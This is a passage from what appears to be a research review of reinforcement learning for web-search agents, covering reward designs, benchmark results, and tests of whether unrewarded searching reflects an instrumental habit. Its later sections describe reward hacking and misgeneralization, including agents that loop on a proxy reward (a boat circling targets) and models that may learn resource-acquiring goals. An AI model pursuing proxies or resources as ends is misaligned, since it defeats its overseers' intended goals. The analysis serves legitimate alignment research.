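|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.0 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
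| GRPO, outcome-only | 46.0 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| GiGPO | 44.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| IGPO | 46.0 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| KnowGPO | 48.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 40.8 |

KnowGPO scored highest on every set. Its average lead over the other three methods is between 2.9 and 3.8 points, slightly less than the 3.8 to 4.2 that the paper's abstract reports. Chen and colleagues also ran KnowGPO with the weight on the step-level advantage set to zero, which turns its formula into ordinary GRPO. That run scored 28.0% on Xbench-2510, where their GRPO baseline scored 34.0%. This six-point gap between two versions of the same method gives an idea of how much chance matters, and it makes the two-point leads on Xbench unconvincing. The gains of more than five points on BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA are stronger evidence.

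Both parts of the method seem to help. Adding the reward for new facts to GRPO, without the grouping, raised the average to 38.4%. Keeping the grouping but replacing that reward with GiGPO's discounted one gave 37.4%.

In a test on 500 questions, KnowGPO's agent also searched slightly less than the GRPO agent, averaging about 9.6 turns per question against 10.2. In one transcript, the agents had to find a word that an article on dragons in children's books quotes from two authors. Both found the right answer, "fluffy", by the eighth turn. The KnowGPO agent stopped there, but the GRPO agent made several more searches, read pages that described dragons as softened, and changed its answer to "softened".

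### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to. GiGPO and IGPO appear in both Zhao and colleagues' study and Chen and colleagues', and they don't reliably beat outcome-only training in either. On the live web, they led it by less than a point on average. ReasonRAG and KnowGPO showed clearer gains, but both used help that wasn't available to the methods in the May study. GPT-4o wrote and ranked steps for ReasonRAG, and KnowGPO used a list of the necessary facts and a strong model to check them. IGPO used only the reference answer and the model's own probabilities, which can be a poor guide to whether a search made progress.

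This makes the absence of StepSearch, which Zhao and colleagues did not retrain, the most important gap in the May study. StepSearch uses information about which documents each question requires, so it has more in common with KnowGPO than with IGPO. The results show that three particular ways of assigning credit do not consistently improve on a final-answer reward, but they do not show whether a reward based on known evidence would. Jin and colleagues tried a retrieval bonus that usually lowered scores, but this does not answer that question either, because the bonus checked only for the answer's exact words.

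The length of the task probably matters as well, because a single final reward has to cover around ten turns in KnowGPO's tests but only two or three searches in the May study. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions almost never need more than eight searches. When they tried to train for longer searches, with a limit of 32 turns in training and testing, outcome-only training averaged 43.25%, six points less than with a limit of four.

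Their models had only seven or eight billion parameters and searched a fixed local corpus to which the researchers had added the gold documents. Web search was too expensive for the study's roughly 100 training runs. A live search engine returns longer and messier text, which could make IGPO's probabilities less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that such text also makes it harder for GiGPO to match one step with another.

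## Agents trained for long research on the open web

An outcome-only reward worked well in the controlled comparison, where questions rarely needed more than three searches, but research on the open web can take dozens of steps. One GAIA question asks for an animal. To answer it, an agent has to identify a bacterium whose genus is named after Copenhagen, find a 2021 article cited on the bacterium's Wikipedia page, and compare that article with papers by two other people. Tasks like this leave more room for unrewarded behaviour, such as checking an answer the agent has already found. They also make it harder for a single final reward to separate good steps from bad ones.

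### Three rewards for the final answer

In 2025 three teams described how they trained agents for such tasks. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on live Google results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, described its research agent in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025). In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented ASearcher, an open-source project that allows much longer attempts. All three agents can search and open web pages.

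| Agent | Starting model | Reward | Length allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | Qwen2.5 7B instruct | F1 score of the answer, or −1 for incorrect format | 10 tool calls |
| Kimi-Researcher | Internal Kimi model | Reward for a right answer, discounted by length | More than 50 rounds |
| ASearcher, smaller agents | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B base | F1 score multiplied by a format score | 32 turns |
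| ASearcher, largest agent | QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | A language model's verdict on the answer | 128 turns |

An overview hosted by Kimi adds that Kimi-Researcher also loses reward for invalid tool calls and for exceeding its limits.

None of these rewards has a term for searching, but the choice of training questions encouraged it. Zheng and colleagues let the untrained model try each question ten times without a search engine, and discarded every question it answered correctly at least once. This brings a_n, the success rate of attempts that answer from memory in the formula for S, close to zero, so training favours searching even when searching rarely succeeds. The number of tool calls rose at every level of difficulty, and on four-step questions, unlike easier ones, it was still rising after training step 34.

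Gao and colleagues selected questions more aggressively. They filtered their existing question sets with an already trained agent, dropping questions it could answer after at most one search. They also trained the largest agent in two stages, and for the second stage they kept only questions that need at least five tool calls. The number of tool calls reached about 40 by step 200, with peaks of 70, and the longest attempts in training exceeded 100. During the second stage, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 42.1% to 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch, another set of hard research questions. Some of this gain may come from training for longer.

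The extra searching seems to have been useful. When Gao and colleagues forced the trained agent to take a minimum number of turns, accuracy improved as they raised the minimum. Without a minimum, the agent was apparently stopping too early, which is the opposite of the over-searching common on short questions.

Moonshot AI's reward discourages long attempts. If a right answer earns r after T steps, step i receives r·γ^(T−i), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Moonshot does not give its value, but if γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 0.63r in a 10-step success and 0.32r in a 23-step success. Yet the trained agent averages 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Either long searching raised accuracy enough to outweigh the discount, or the model already searched at length before this training. Moonshot also built tasks that are difficult or impossible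 to solve without tools. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Agents can evidently learn a way of searching on a fixed collection and use it on the open web, at least for short questions. Gao and colleagues gave several seven-billion-parameter agents the same web tools and had a language model grade the answers. Their own agent averaged 62.9% after training only on a local copy of Wikipedia and 61.7% after training on the web. DeepResearcher scored 58.3%, and Search-R1, which also trained locally, scored 59.0%. For short questions, these results are evidence against Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that training on the live web is a fundamental requirement for robust research skills.

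### Checking an answer already found

Each team reports useful behaviour that it did not reward directly, and calls it emergent. The table lists the main examples. "Illustrated" means the evidence is selected cases or a description, with no count of how often the behaviour occurs.

| Agent | Behaviour | Evidence | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | Plans its research | Illustrated | The prompt asks for a plan |
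| DeepResearcher | Checks a found answer | Illustrated | The prompt calls every question complex |
| DeepResearcher | Changes a query after poor results | Illustrated | The tool's description recommends it |
| DeepResearcher | Declines to answer | Illustrated | A refusal earns no less than a wrong answer |
| ASearcher | Checks a found answer | Illustrated | Training favoured questions that need many calls |
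| ASearcher | Reconsiders its conclusions | Certain words counted | The starting model was already a reasoning model |
| Kimi-Researcher | Resolves conflicting sources | Illustrated | Some training tasks may have required it |
| Kimi-Researcher | Checks answers to easy questions | Illustrated | The length discount works against it |

Zheng and colleagues write that they trained DeepResearcher without human priors. Planning is the weakest example of this, because their prompt instructs the model to first think about the research plan or what to search next. In the description of the search tool, they also instruct it to search again when the last result was not relevant, which is most of what they call reflection.

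They call the agent's refusals honesty, but the agent may instead be learning to stop answering. An F1 reward scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues' agent gradually stopped answering under such a reward. A few sensible refusals aren't enough to tell whether an agent knows its limits or is starting to do the same.

Cross-checking is harder to dismiss as a by-product of training. In one transcript, DeepResearcher finds the correct answer with its first tool call and then makes further calls to verify it. The reward here is the same with or without the check, but a habit of checking could raise the average reward, because the agent can't be sure its first result is right and web pages often disagree. Like the third query about McComb, though, the checking could also be a harmless extra that training reinforced along with everything else in successful attempts.

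In ASearcher's example, the GAIA question about the animal, the agent finds the correct answer, mice, then spends more turns verifying its earlier conclusions before it reports. Gao and colleagues gave the same question to Search-o1, which uses the same QwQ model without reinforcement learning for search. It found the right articles but failed to notice a wrong conclusion. This suggests that the agent learned to check its conclusions through training, but the two systems also use different instructions, and a single question is weak evidence.

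Gao and colleagues counted some words in the agent's attempts during training. "Wait", "however" and "alternatively", which they take as signs of reflection, became more common. "Doc" and "mention", which they take as references to outside sources, also became more common after about step 200. But longer attempts contain more of most words, and an agent can write "wait" without checking anything.

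Thaki Cloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, a secondary account, describes the agent as comparing contradictory sources and searching again even when a question looks easy. The length discount cannot have produced this behavior, because it favors answering sooner. If the agent has an answer that is 80% likely to be right, answering now has an expected reward of 0.8r, where r is the reward for a right answer. If it checks first and answers in the next step, the decision to check receives γ times the reward. With γ at 0.95, checking has the higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer above 84%.

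Kimi-Researcher may be the best of the three examples of an agent learning a habit because it was useful, but that depends on how often it checks its answers and on what the internal Kimi model did before this training. None of the three accounts gives figures for how often the agent kept searching after finding the right answer, before and after training.

Some newer systems build checking into the task. In *FALCA* (2026), each attempt is a loop between a searcher and a falsifier, and training uses a score for every turn. If an agent trained this way checks its work, that doesn't show that a reward for the final answer alone would teach it to do so.

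### Why long attempts strain a single reward

*REDSearcher* (2026) reports that attempts in this kind of training often reach 128,000 tokens. GRPO with an outcome-only reward still assigns one advantage to the whole attempt. The table uses a simplified calculation to show why this gets worse as attempts get longer. It compares attempts of three and thirty steps, with eight attempts per question, assuming that each step goes right with probability 0.9 and that an attempt succeeds only if every step does.

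| | 3 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 73% | 4% |
| Chance that all eight attempts fail | 0.003% | 71% |
| Share of good steps in a failed attempt | 63% | 90% |

On the longer task, every attempt fails in most groups, so the agent learns nothing from them. When a group does contain a success, training discourages every step of the failed attempts, although nine in ten of those steps were good. These figures overstate the problem because real agents can recover from a bad step, but both effects grow as tasks get longer.

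Developers can avoid some of the total failures by choosing questions the agent sometimes answers correctly. Gao and colleagues discarded existing questions that their trained agent never got right in 16 attempts. This saves computation, but the agent never practises on the hardest questions, where credit for partial progress might help most.

### Partial credit for failed attempts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 14,000 successful attempts by OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions about facts that are very hard to find, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 4.7% after imitation and to 15.3% after reinforcement learning. An outcome-only reward can therefore improve an agent substantially on long tasks if the agent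 is already good enough when reinforcement learning begins.

InfoAgent's long searches came largely from the examples it imitated. In a shorter run, the agent trained without the examples made 9.7 tool calls per BrowseComp question and got 3.0% right, while the agent trained with them made 33.5 calls and got 10.0% right. The length of the examples also made a difference, as a model that imitated only attempts with at least ten calls averaged 37.1 calls on BrowseComp, while one that imitated only shorter attempts averaged 8.8. InfoAgent's long searches are therefore poor evidence that a reward for answers is enough to produce long searching.

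For the test of partial credit, Zhang and colleagues used the list of people, places and things that had gone into each synthetic question. A small language model checked which of them appeared in the text the agent had retrieved. A failed attempt then earned λ times the share it had found. (The paper prints the formula with a maximum where it must mean a minimum, since a maximum would give every attempt the full reward.)

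The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | No bonus | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

At the higher setting, the bonus raised the average reward during training by about 0.2, which means many failed attempts received it. Accuracy still fell slightly on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The bonus went to the whole attempt, so the search that found the evidence got no clear credit. The training questions may also have been easy enough for the ordinary reward to teach most of what was needed.

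Their choice of questions supports the second explanation. They kept only questions that the agent had answered correctly in a quarter to three-quarters of its attempts. At a success rate of one quarter, all eight attempts in a group fail about 10% of the time, and at one half, only 0.4% of the time. So the filter had already removed most of the groups in which a bonus would have been the only source of learning. At the higher setting, a failed attempt could also earn 0.9, the same problem as with Jin and colleagues' largest retrieval bonus. The test is good evidence against a large bonus of this kind on moderately hard questions, but weak evidence about credit for individual steps, which they did not try.

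### Reducing the blame on good steps

The method in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, SSPO, keeps the reward for the final answer (plus a small format reward) and changes how strongly training blames each step of a failed attempt. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. Here the copy, or teacher, sees a few pieces of evidence for the right answer, which a stronger model collected in advance, and the wrong answer that the agent gave. The program then computes how probable each of the agent's steps is for the teacher, P_T, and for the agent itself, P_S. In a failed attempt with a negative advantage, the step's advantage is multiplied by

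w = min(P_S/P_T, 1 + ε),

where ε limits how far the blame can grow. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.82 and ε is 0.2. A step that the teacher finds twice as probable as the agent does gets −0.41. A step that the teacher finds half as probable gets −0.98. Successful attempts keep their ordinary advantages.

The SSPO paper trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method after the same round of imitation training. The table gives accuracy in percent. FRAMES is a set of factual questions that need several sources.

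| Training | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES | Turns per BrowseComp question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.7 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 37.7 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 47.3 | 69.8 | 38.0 |
| SSPO | 15.7 | 49.3 | 73.0 | 39.4 |

SSPO improved on imitation by about twice as much as GRPO did, and its average after 100 training steps was higher than GRPO's after 200. Scoring the agent's steps added only about 5% overhead to each training step. The differences of two or three points are modest, but they appear on all three tests, and both methods started from the same model.

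On a subset of BrowseComp, after 50 training steps, GRPO scored 12.8% and SSPO 14.5%. Without the evidence, SSPO scored 12.4%. SSPO's gain, like KnowGPO's, therefore seems to depend on information about each question that an ordinary outcome-only reward doesn't use.

SSPO also avoids training the agent to copy the teacher, which matters because the teacher can see the evidence and so needs to search less. On 50 training questions, the model averaged 17.7 turns without the evidence and 3.5 with it. An agent trained to imitate the teacher also learned to take fewer turns, even though it did not have the evidence. It averaged 30.9 turns on the BrowseComp subset, compared with 36.1 under GRPO, and scored a point lower.

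SSPO multiplies advantages by w, which is always positive, so a good search in a failed attempt gets a smaller penalty but never a reward. If every attempt at a question earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and multiplying them changes nothing, so SSPO doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails.

The steps that SSPO penalizes less tend to be short checks of a single fact. In one example, the agent searches for a named employee together with the field mentioned in the question, and the penalty shrinks. In another step, it sends four overlapping queries at once, and the penalty grows. The agent still gets no direct reward for cross-checking, but training discourages focused checks less than other steps.

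### A signal when every attempt gets the same reward

*ARBOR* deals with groups of attempts whose answers give no basis for comparing them. A language model compares better and worse attempts at the same question and writes criteria describing what the better ones did, for example in choosing queries or deciding when to stop. ARBOR keeps a criterion only if its scores differ between attempts and rise with answer quality. It then merges criteria from many questions into general ones, reuses them, and discards those that stop being informative.

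At each training step, a language model compares pairs of attempts under two of these criteria. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The program averages each attempt's results, subtracts the group's mean, shrinks negative values and adds a tenth of the result to the ordinary reward. The score covers the whole attempt, so it is not a step-level reward.

For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all attempts received the same ordinary reward in 40.7% of groups. Every attempt was right in 23.5% of groups and wrong in 14.3%, and in the rest of the 40.7% all attempts had the same partial score. With ARBOR's addition, the share of groups with identical rewards fell to 23.4%, and the share in which every attempt was wrong and received the same reward fell to 5.6%. Average accuracy on four multi-hop question sets rose from 56.9% under GRPO to 61.1%. The gains for the four- and fourteen-billion-parameter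 models were 4.0 and 2.0 points.

Comparing failed attempts doesn't necessarily produce a good training signal. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a slight preference between two failed attempts can count for as much as a right answer, as with ReSearch's format reward. ARBOR reduces this risk by checking that its criteria agree with the quality of answers, but this check can't confirm a judgment about a group in which every attempt failed. ARBOR's experiments also used short questions, not BrowseComp. Such groups should be more common on longer tasks, so ARBOR might help more there, but the judge would have to compare much longer attempts.

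ARBOR also shows how easily training can end up rewarding agents for cross-checking their answers, even when nobody writes that criterion by hand. Its second most used criterion, applied to 84 groups, favours agents that stop once they have enough evidence and have cross-validated it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know much less about the rewards behind the best commercial agents. When DeepResearcher appeared in April 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent but, according to Zheng and colleagues, had not published the detailed method. Two months later, Moonshot's account of Kimi-Researcher was unusually specific and gave the discount formula, but it left out the value of γ, so outsiders can't calculate how much an extra search lowers the reward.

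Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, creates helper agents and gives them parts of a task to work on in parallel. Training uses verifiable rewards, which a program can check, and reinforces only the orchestrator's behaviour. The helpers stay frozen, which the report says is to avoid unclear credit assignment and unstable training. Unlike SSPO and ARBOR, this approach handles long attempts by reducing the number of decisions that the reward has to cover. Because the helpers are frozen, the way they search comes from earlier training.

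The details of that earlier training are often undisclosed. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that can search and browse, the review *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the specific training methods and datasets as undisclosed. The reward can be even harder to describe for tasks without a checkable answer. According to Kimi's page on the K2 model, a critic estimates the reward for such tasks, and training keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that can be verified. If such a critic gives higher scores to well-sourced reports, it may reward extra searching even though no formula includes searches. One would therefore need the critic's criteria and the training examples, as well as the formula, to tell whether a commercial agent's checking went unrewarded.

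## Whether unrewarded searching is better evidence of an instrumental habit

An agent has an instrumental habit of gathering information if it learned to do so because this served other goals, and if it keeps that disposition when the task changes. Its training history bears mainly on the first condition, and only its later behaviour can show whether it meets the second. So one can reasonably consider unrewarded searching much better evidence, slightly better or hardly better, depending on which condition seems to be in doubt.

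### A direct reward leaves little to explain

If a developer rewards every useful search, almost any model able to call a search engine would learn to search, whether or not it acquired a wider disposition to gather information. Searching is less expected, and therefore more informative, when the developer rewards only right answers.

Bayes's theorem makes this precise. Let H be the hypothesis that training gave the agent an instrumental habit, and let E be the observation that the agent searches regularly by the end of training. Then

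P(H | E) = P(H)·P(E | H) / [P(H)·P(E | H) + P(not H)·P(E | not H)].

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume that H had a probability of 20% before anyone looked at the agent.

| What the developer rewards | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | Probability of H after seeing E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Right answers and each useful search | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% |

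The agent rewarded directly for searching is more likely to search, but its searching is almost no evidence of the habit because it would probably have searched without the habit too. The other agent is three times as likely to search if it has the habit, so seeing it search more than doubles the probability that it does.

Three times may be too high an estimate. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines claims that a language model is anxious, addicted or helpless. It argues that a response is evidence of a particular process only after researchers exclude the other ways of producing it. For language models, it considers extrapolation from training text the most critical of these, and none of the 43 studies it audited had excluded it. Leaving out the search reward excludes one rival explanation for a search agent's behaviour, but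 the agent may still search because the template offers the search engine or because of what the model learned about tools before this training.

That earlier learning can have a large effect. The models that Sun and colleagues tested overused tools by default, and they behaved almost the same when told to use tools "only if necessary" as they did with a neutral prompt. If a model without the habit had a 50% chance of searching regularly, the 43% in the table would fall to 23%.

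How an agent's searching changed is therefore more informative than whether it searches. Jin and colleagues' agent stopped searching when its engine returned random passages, while agents with the same starting model and working engines continued. Earlier training can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all the agents. If the developers had rewarded every search regardless of the results, the reward would have encouraged the agent with the useless engine to keep searching.

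### Right answers reinforce searching too

The contrast between the two kinds of reward looks weaker in light of Turner (2022). *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and is not necessarily something the agent wants. The argument covers algorithms such as PPO, although Turner had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model changes it. On this view, it matters little whether the developer meant to reward the query or the later answer, since training strengthened the query either way.

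With GRPO, an outcome-only reward and a reward for searching can have identical effects. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question. Three search and are right, and two answer from memory and are wrong. An outcome-only reward assigns 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reward of 1 for searching and nothing for correct answers would assign the same numbers. Under either reward, the attempts that search get an advantage of +0.82 and the others −1.22, so the model changes in the same way. If every group looked like this, both rewards would produce the same agent. Calling its searching "unrewarded" would then describe only the developer's formula, and no later test of the agent could reveal which reward had been used.

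Turner makes the same point with an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Likewise, if a search agent always needs the engine to earn its reward, training selects for sending queries as strongly as for achieving the rewarded outcome.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend this idea to training on many tasks. They expect models, other things being equal, to learn a goal more readily the more consistently it correlates with reward. Many tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring them even if no reward is given for it directly. The correlation need not be perfect, they add, since a model might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it doesn't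 increase reward. They are writing about systems far more capable than today's search agents and call much of their reasoning pre-formal, but the mechanism applies to information at least as naturally as to money.

Some evidence suggests that outcome-only rewards lead models to use tools more than a task requires. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, studied models that use tools for mathematics. Under an outcome-only reward, the number of tool calls rose by up to 65% during training. When the reward also accounted for efficiency, calls fell by about 67% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one with no loss of accuracy, so the extra calls had evidently not been helping.

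The comparison of finished models is less convincing. On easy school-level problems, four models with this kind of training averaged 1.42 calls per problem, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models. But one of the four averaged 3.09, and the other three averaged 0.87.

How much the difference between the rewards matters therefore depends on how often searching failed to improve the model's answers in training. This happens when the model already knows the answer, or when the results are useless or misleading. An outcome-only reward doesn't favour searching on those questions, but a reward for searching still does. Search-R1's training set included such questions, but the developers of DeepResearcher and ASearcher filtered many of them out of theirs.

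In the invented example, such filtering might raise the chance of regular searching to 0.90 with the habit and 0.80 without it. Seeing the agent search would then raise the probability of H only from 20% to 22%, almost the same as under a direct reward. Unrewarded searching is much better evidence than rewarded searching only when the agent had a fair chance of succeeding without searching.

### What each kind of training can show

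Unrewarded searching is relevant to instrumental convergence, particularly to whether useful subgoals arise when nobody asks for them. Searching that a developer rewarded directly can't show whether they do, even if it turns out to be useful.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, looked for unrewarded information gathering in a simpler setting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to play small games, with no bonus for exploring. The objective was greedy, meaning the agent always took the action it assigned the highest value. In one game, the agent repeatedly chose one of three slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. After each episode, the payouts changed with probability 1/n, so anything the agent learned stayed useful for n episodes on average.

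The table gives the agent's score in each game, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and a player with perfect knowledge scores 1. In the second game, the agent had to cross a grid of ice with holes in it.

| Average episodes before a change (n) | Slot machine | Ice grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

At n = 30 the agent beat the 0.61 scored by Thompson sampling, an established method that deliberately balances trying arms against using the best one. When the agent could remember only 32 tokens of past play instead of 1,024, its slot-machine score fell to −0.05. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that an agent seeking only reward will explore, but that it stops exploring when it can't reuse or remember what it learns.

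This result would be expected if the agents explored because it was useful, but total reward is a poor measure of exploration. At n = 1 the slot machine changes after every episode, so no strategy can beat chance, and Thompson sampling also scored about zero. An agent that still explored just as much would have got the same score. The counts of visited squares on the ice grid measure exploration more directly. In ten trials on one grid, the agents roamed widely at first and later kept mostly to paths that led to the goal.

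Rentschler and Roberts also retrained the agent so that its choices got no credit for rewards after the current episode. In the slot-machine game, this meant that training never credited a choice for the information it provided, yet the agent explored about as well as before. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary almost randomly while it has little experience, so it happens to try different arms and then settles on a good one. If so, it gathered information without having learned that information is useful. On the ice grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so credit for later rewards did matter there. The lack of a reward for exploring therefore doesn't show that the agent explored because exploring served its goal.

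Directly rewarded searching is relevant to a different worry, that an agent will come to treat information as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small reward for a means can have this effect. Its example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a means state with a reward of −1 for each step the agent spends there, and a goal state with a reward of M. An agent in the waiting state reaches the means state with probability ε per step. It can then move to the goal state, after which it returns to waiting.

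With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to the means, moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The best policy is then to stay there forever, even though this loses 1 per step under the original reward.

This happens in the example because the agent can't return to the goal often but can repeat the means freely. A search agent is in a similar position, because answering ends the attempt while another search is usually available, though the limit on turns makes the problem smaller than in the example. Marklund and colleagues describe real agents that behaved this way. One, playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward, climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Another steered a boat in circles to keep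 hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

A reward that is a pure potential difference, as in TIPS, gives an agent nothing for waiting near the goal. The TIPS agent's searching is therefore nearly as informative as that of an agent rewarded only for outcomes, at least as far as incentives go. StepSearch falls in between because it can reward unhelpful evidence, but only once.

An agent with an incentive to search for its own sake won't necessarily do so. If Turner is right about what rewards do, rewarding searches might only instil a strong habit of writing queries. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

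An agent can also keep pursuing an unrewarded means after it stops being useful, as the key-collecting agent described earlier did. Ngo and colleagues note that the agent had more boxes to open than keys during training, so every key was worth collecting then. Rewarding a means directly is still more likely to make an agent pursue it as an end in itself, because the agent can be rewarded for the means even when the means doesn't help achieve the goal.

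### Actions and habits in animals

A sceptic could accept all this and still reply that an agent's history does little to settle the question, and that we should instead test what the agent does once searching stops being useful.

Psychologists have faced the same problem with rats. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press it because it wants the food or because pressing has become automatic, and the two look alike during training. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published experiments that could tell them apart, and Dickinson's later work developed the distinction between actions and habits.

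*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual test for habit. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and receives an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers pellets, because a rat that received them could learn during the test that pressing leads to something bad. If the rat presses less than a control animal that still likes the pellets, its pressing depended on the value of the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit.

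The amount of training is a poor predictor of whether a habit forms. In one of the procedures Bouton reviews, rats were still pressing for the sake of the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses, while in another, about 360 were enough to create a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many such studies found no habit even after extensive training.

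Predictability seems to matter more. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press when a tone sounded. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, while those that could earn it during only half the tones continued to respond to the food's value, although both groups had earned the same number of pellets. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the result is certain. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to work the same way, but an experiment could test whether a model whose training questions always required a search forms a stronger habit than one that sometimes did better without searching.

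The training algorithm doesn't establish whether searching is a habit either. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes research that links goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning, in which an agent predicts the results of its actions, and habits to model-free learning, in which it doesn't. PPO and GRPO are model-free, but search agents trained with them aren't necessarily limited to habits. A neural network can learn to predict and plan internally even when its training algorithm does neither, and Ngo and colleagues cite several small systems that appear to have done so.

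### Testing a frozen agent

Freezing an agent's weights serves much the same purpose as withholding food pellets in an animal experiment, because the agent can no longer learn from rewards during the test. But it can still learn from the text it reads, so the cleanest measure is whether it sends a first query before seeing any results, since later queries reflect how it reacts to what it finds.

An experimenter could make searching useless by having the engine return random passages while the agent answers several questions in one conversation. The experimenter would then ask a new question. A control group would get the same questions with a working engine. This control is necessary because Xie and colleagues found that over-searching compounds over the turns of a conversation.

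If the experimenter just told the agent that the engine is broken, the result would be harder to interpret. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes caused by a description from changes caused by the consequences of a machine's own actions. An agent that reads about a broken engine may stop searching because people in its training text usually stop using broken tools. That explanation is weaker if the agent stops only after its own searches have failed.

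A penalty for searching has to appear in the prompt, because a frozen agent can't respond to one that exists only in the training program. Suppose a right answer earns five points. If a search would raise the agent's chance of being right from 40% to 80%, it adds 0.4·5 = 2 points on average. An agent that uses searching as a means to right answers should therefore search if the penalty is one point but not if it is three.

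The experimenter can make searches redundant by supplying the evidence in advance. The control prompt should contain the same amount of irrelevant text, in case the agent reacts merely to a longer prompt. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a similar precaution. Before one test, the mice drank their fill of the flavour they had been working for, and before the other they drank a different flavour. If they pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, a full stomach alone could not explain the difference.

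The experimenter can also set tasks where more information cannot help, such as sorting a list of numbers or guessing a coin toss that a program has not yet made. Some agents would call a tool on these tasks even without any search training. When Zeng and colleagues offered models only irrelevant tools, leading models correctly called none of them in about 80% of cases, and open models in about 63%.

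The table gives the results one would expect from three kinds of agent.

| Change | Searches as a means | Searches from habit | Treats searching as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine returns random passages | Stops once this is evident | Continues | Looks for another source |
| Each search has a visible price | Drops the least useful searches first | Changes little | Gives up points to keep searching |
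| Evidence supplied in advance | Answers | Searches anyway | Searches for something new |
| Information cannot help | Does not search | Searches if the task resembles training | Searches |

The hardest cases to tell apart are an agent that searches out of habit and one that wants information for its own sake. One way to distinguish them is to replace the search engine with an unfamiliar tool, such as a list of documents the agent can open. A habit of writing queries should not carry over easily to the new tool, but an agent that wants information for its own sake should open documents it doesn't need.

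An agent may also continue searching because it can't tell that the results are bad. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that failure on a test of goals may reflect a lack of ability. The frozen Search-R1 agent that Rousseau and colleagues tested almost never commented on the quality of its documents, so its apparent persistence could come from not recognizing bad results. A simple check is to show the same model the passages separately and ask whether they are relevant to the question.

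These tests can show that a disposition carries over, but the agent's training history still matters, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion. Suppose an agent keeps searching on tasks where information can't help, and that an agent with an instrumental habit would do this with probability 0.7 (the figures are again invented). If the agent was trained only on right answers, the probability without the habit might be 0.1, and the result would raise the probability of H from 43% to 84%. If the agent was rewarded directly for searching, the probability without the habit might be 0.6, because the reward alone could have created the disposition even if the agent had never learned that information serves other goals. The result would then raise the probability of H only from 21% to 24%. Both agents have a habit of searching, but only the first agent's result is strong evidence about how usefulness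 turns into habit.

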